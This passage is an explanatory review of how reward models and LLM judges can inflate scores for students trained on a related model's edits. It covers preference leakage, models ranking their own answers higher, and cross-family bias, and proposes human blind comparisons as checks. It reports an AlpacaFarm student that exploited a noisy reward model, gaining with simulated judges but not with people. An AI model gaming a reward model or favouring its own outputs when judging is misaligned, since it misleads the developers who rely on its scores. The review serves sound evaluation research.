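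In one comparison, five human annotators read four systems' answers to 100 prompts and chose the one they liked best for each. The student trained on continuous token rewards received 45.23% of the votes, when equal shares would have been 25%. Even if the five had always agreed, leaving only 100 independent votes, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so the lead is too large to be luck. This shows that people could see an improvement too, not only GPT-4. It does not validate the token labels, because the annotators judged whole responses, and a student can improve overall while also learning to avoid "have". The annotators had also all taken TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, so they may not have been the best judges of dialect.

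Xu and colleagues had Claude judge how often each student's responses beat those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with no human comparison. The student trained on Claude-2's edits with token rewards won 51.6% of comparisons, and the one trained on the same edits with whole-response rewards won 51.2%. The baseline, trained on ordinary preferences, won 46.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gain that came with the edits could mean that the edits were good, or that Claude favoured responses shaped by a related model.

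Even the size of the gain is uncertain. According to a caption, the results for other models come from *AlpacaFarm*, where the judges were a pool of simulated annotators and the matching baseline won 46.8%. If the 46.5% also came from there, the five-point gain is a difference between win rates from different judges. Changing the judge can easily shift a win rate by that much. In *AlpacaFarm*'s own tests, simulated judges preferred GPT-4 to Davinci003 in 79.0% of comparisons, while people preferred it in 69.8%.

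The same environment produced a clear example of a student that improved only in the eyes of its own labellers. Its developers trained students on choices from different sources and measured how often their responses beat Davinci003's:

| Source of the training choices | Wins according to simulated judges | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 36.7% | 44% |
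| Simulated annotators | 46.8% | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | Not reported | 50% |
| People | Not reported | 55% |

The student gained ten points when rated by the simulated judges but none when rated by people. Yet these judges matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the failure to noise that its developers had added to the training choices to imitate human disagreement, which made the reward model easier to exploit. Choices from a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt produced a student that people did prefer. A model's labels can therefore improve a student, but measuring that improvement requires a different source of judgement.

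The simulated judges ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which supports simulated evaluation. For the human ranking, however, the developers had retrained the main methods on people's choices. The correlation is therefore a good reason to use simulation for choosing a method, but a weaker reason to trust a simulated judge's assessment of a model trained on simulated labels.

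### How much can a related judge inflate a score?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small open model on each set of answers. Each of the three larger models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The score compares what two judges make of the same two students. For each student, let w be its win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and m the average of its win rates from the two judges. The preference leakage score is the average, over both students, of:

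(w − m) / m

In one test, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure was 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure was 16.9% above their average. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points, which here is 18.3.

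Average scores ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%. The pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini gave 23.6% for one student model and 27.9% for another, while GPT-4o with Llama gave about zero and 1.7%. They also depended heavily on how the student had learned, as these results for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair show:

| What the student received from its teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responses to imitate | 23.6% |
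| Choices between pairs of responses | 5.2% |
| Four example responses in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues did not test training on edits. A method that rewards inserted words, such as FIGA, trains the student on the editor's own writing, much as imitation does, while a method that only penalises the student's words is closer to learning from choices. The inflation for an edit-trained student could therefore fall anywhere between the figures for those two cases, probably depending on how much of the editor's writing the student learns.

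Bias was also higher when the teacher and judge were more closely related. It averaged 23.6% when they were the same model, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series by the same company. Xu and colleagues used Claude-2 as the editor and a judge described only as Claude, so their evaluation could belong in either the same-model or the same-series group.

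Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems. The judges showed bias even though they did little better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source.

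On pairs that people had already judged, GPT-4's mistakes as a judge favoured students related to it by 17.8 percentage points. A prompt warning against this bias did not help (18.3 points), and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure only to 15.6. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

### A model that grades its own work

When one model writes, edits and rewards, no other model can catch what it misses. The self-revising student from He and colleagues, described earlier, was partly protected because the training program checked its final answer and gave it the result. Open-ended writing has no such check, so a model that treats "have" as an error would replace the word when editing and penalise it when judging.

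The closest recent evidence comes from models that ranked their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes well isn't counted as biased merely for ranking its own answer highly.

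All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about as large without a scoring guide, at 1.26 places in a smaller sample. Naming the writers reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding names is little protection. A review by physicians was still incomplete, so in some cases a model may have been right about its own answer and the other seven wrong.

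Self-preference is not universal, however. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers judged equally good. They counted how often a model chose its own answer regardless of the order, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own writing, nine favoured other models' writing, and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good, and human experts agreed with them in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

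Self-preference may also depend on whether a model's prose is visible. In an experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections made by themselves and by other models, with no differences in writing style to reveal which model had made them. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. An editor model changes style and phrasing, so training on its edits offers little of the protection that hiding style may provide.

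### Would another company's model be independent?

A natural remedy is to use a judge from a different company, which removes a real bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare each other's answers to 194 prompts, with no judge scoring its own text. Each family's answers received more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. On a subset that people had also judged, accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited its own judges and found smaller differences of 3.80 points for Gemma and 2.63 for Llama.

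*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found hardly any such premium when it reanalysed a different experiment, in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model had written one set of the descriptions, so the data could show whether it favoured its own. The own-model premium was 1.9 percentage points and not statistically significant. The test would very probably have detected a premium of five points but could not exclude one below about four. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

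All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time.

These findings are compatible. Ansari's team and Awuni's team compared models' answers with each other, so a model family's habits could easily affect the results. In the data Żatuchin used, one option was always written by a human, so a strong general preference for model-written text could decide most choices regardless of any preference for a particular model. The medical study also used much newer models. It seems likely that judge models share broad preferences and, in some tasks, also have a smaller preference for their own family.

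If so, changing the judge removes only the smaller part. Suppose people see no difference between a student before and after training, and would choose the trained version 50% of the time. Suppose also that a taste common to all judge models adds 15 points to its win rate, and that a judge from the editor's family adds another 5:

| Judge | Wins for the trained student |
|---|---|
| A model from the editor's family | 70% |
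| Another company's model | 65% |
| People | 50% |

The second model would appear to confirm the first, and adding judges from ten more companies would only make the result look more certain. Models from different companies edit so similarly that they could also wrongly confirm the edits of a model that expands every "can't" to "cannot".

Most of the measurements above compare models with other models, so they can miss preferences that the models share. A preference leakage score near zero, like the one for GPT-4o and Llama, could mean that both judges are fair, or that both favour the same features in both students. Ansari and colleagues used the judgements of seven other models as their baseline, so their figure of 1.22 places excludes any preference common to all eight.

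A taste that models share is not necessarily a mistake. Röttger and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the models' versions of their own paragraphs. But only people's choices could show that, and for the product descriptions those choices went the other way. Another company's model is still a better judge than the model that made the edits, but it cannot replace a human reader.

### Checks from outside the loop

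To test token labels, developers can ask people to mark errors in new drafts without showing them the edits. Translation researchers have done this on a much larger scale than a test of a reward model needs. Developers should sample penalised and unpenalised words separately, because otherwise the many unpenalised words will dominate the result. A sample of about 400 penalised words is enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that people consider wrong. The unpenalised sample shows how many errors the reward model misses. Several people should mark each draft, since the annotators in Kreutzer and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about which words were wrong. How often those people agree with each other is also a fair standard for judging how well the reward model agrees with them.

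Blind comparisons test the finished student by showing raters two responses in random order without telling them which student wrote each. One student should have learned from the edit-derived labels, and the other from the same drafts by a different method, so that any difference comes from the labels. Around 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a true preference of 55% to 45%. This need not be expensive. *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for people to evaluate one model on 805 prompts. Its raters, like its simulated judges, also preferred longer responses, so the two students' responses should be similar in length. The raters should include the readers whom the student will serve, because an all-American panel might approve of "has" for the same reason the editor did.

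For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers or run tests without relying on a judge's taste. They can build a similar test for wording by changing clean text in two ways. Some changes introduce definite errors, such as "The committee has decide". Others substitute an alternative that reference works accept, such as "The committee have decided". A sound reward model should penalise only the definite errors. If it gives "have" and "decide" the same penalty, it fails the test, however closely it agrees with its editor.
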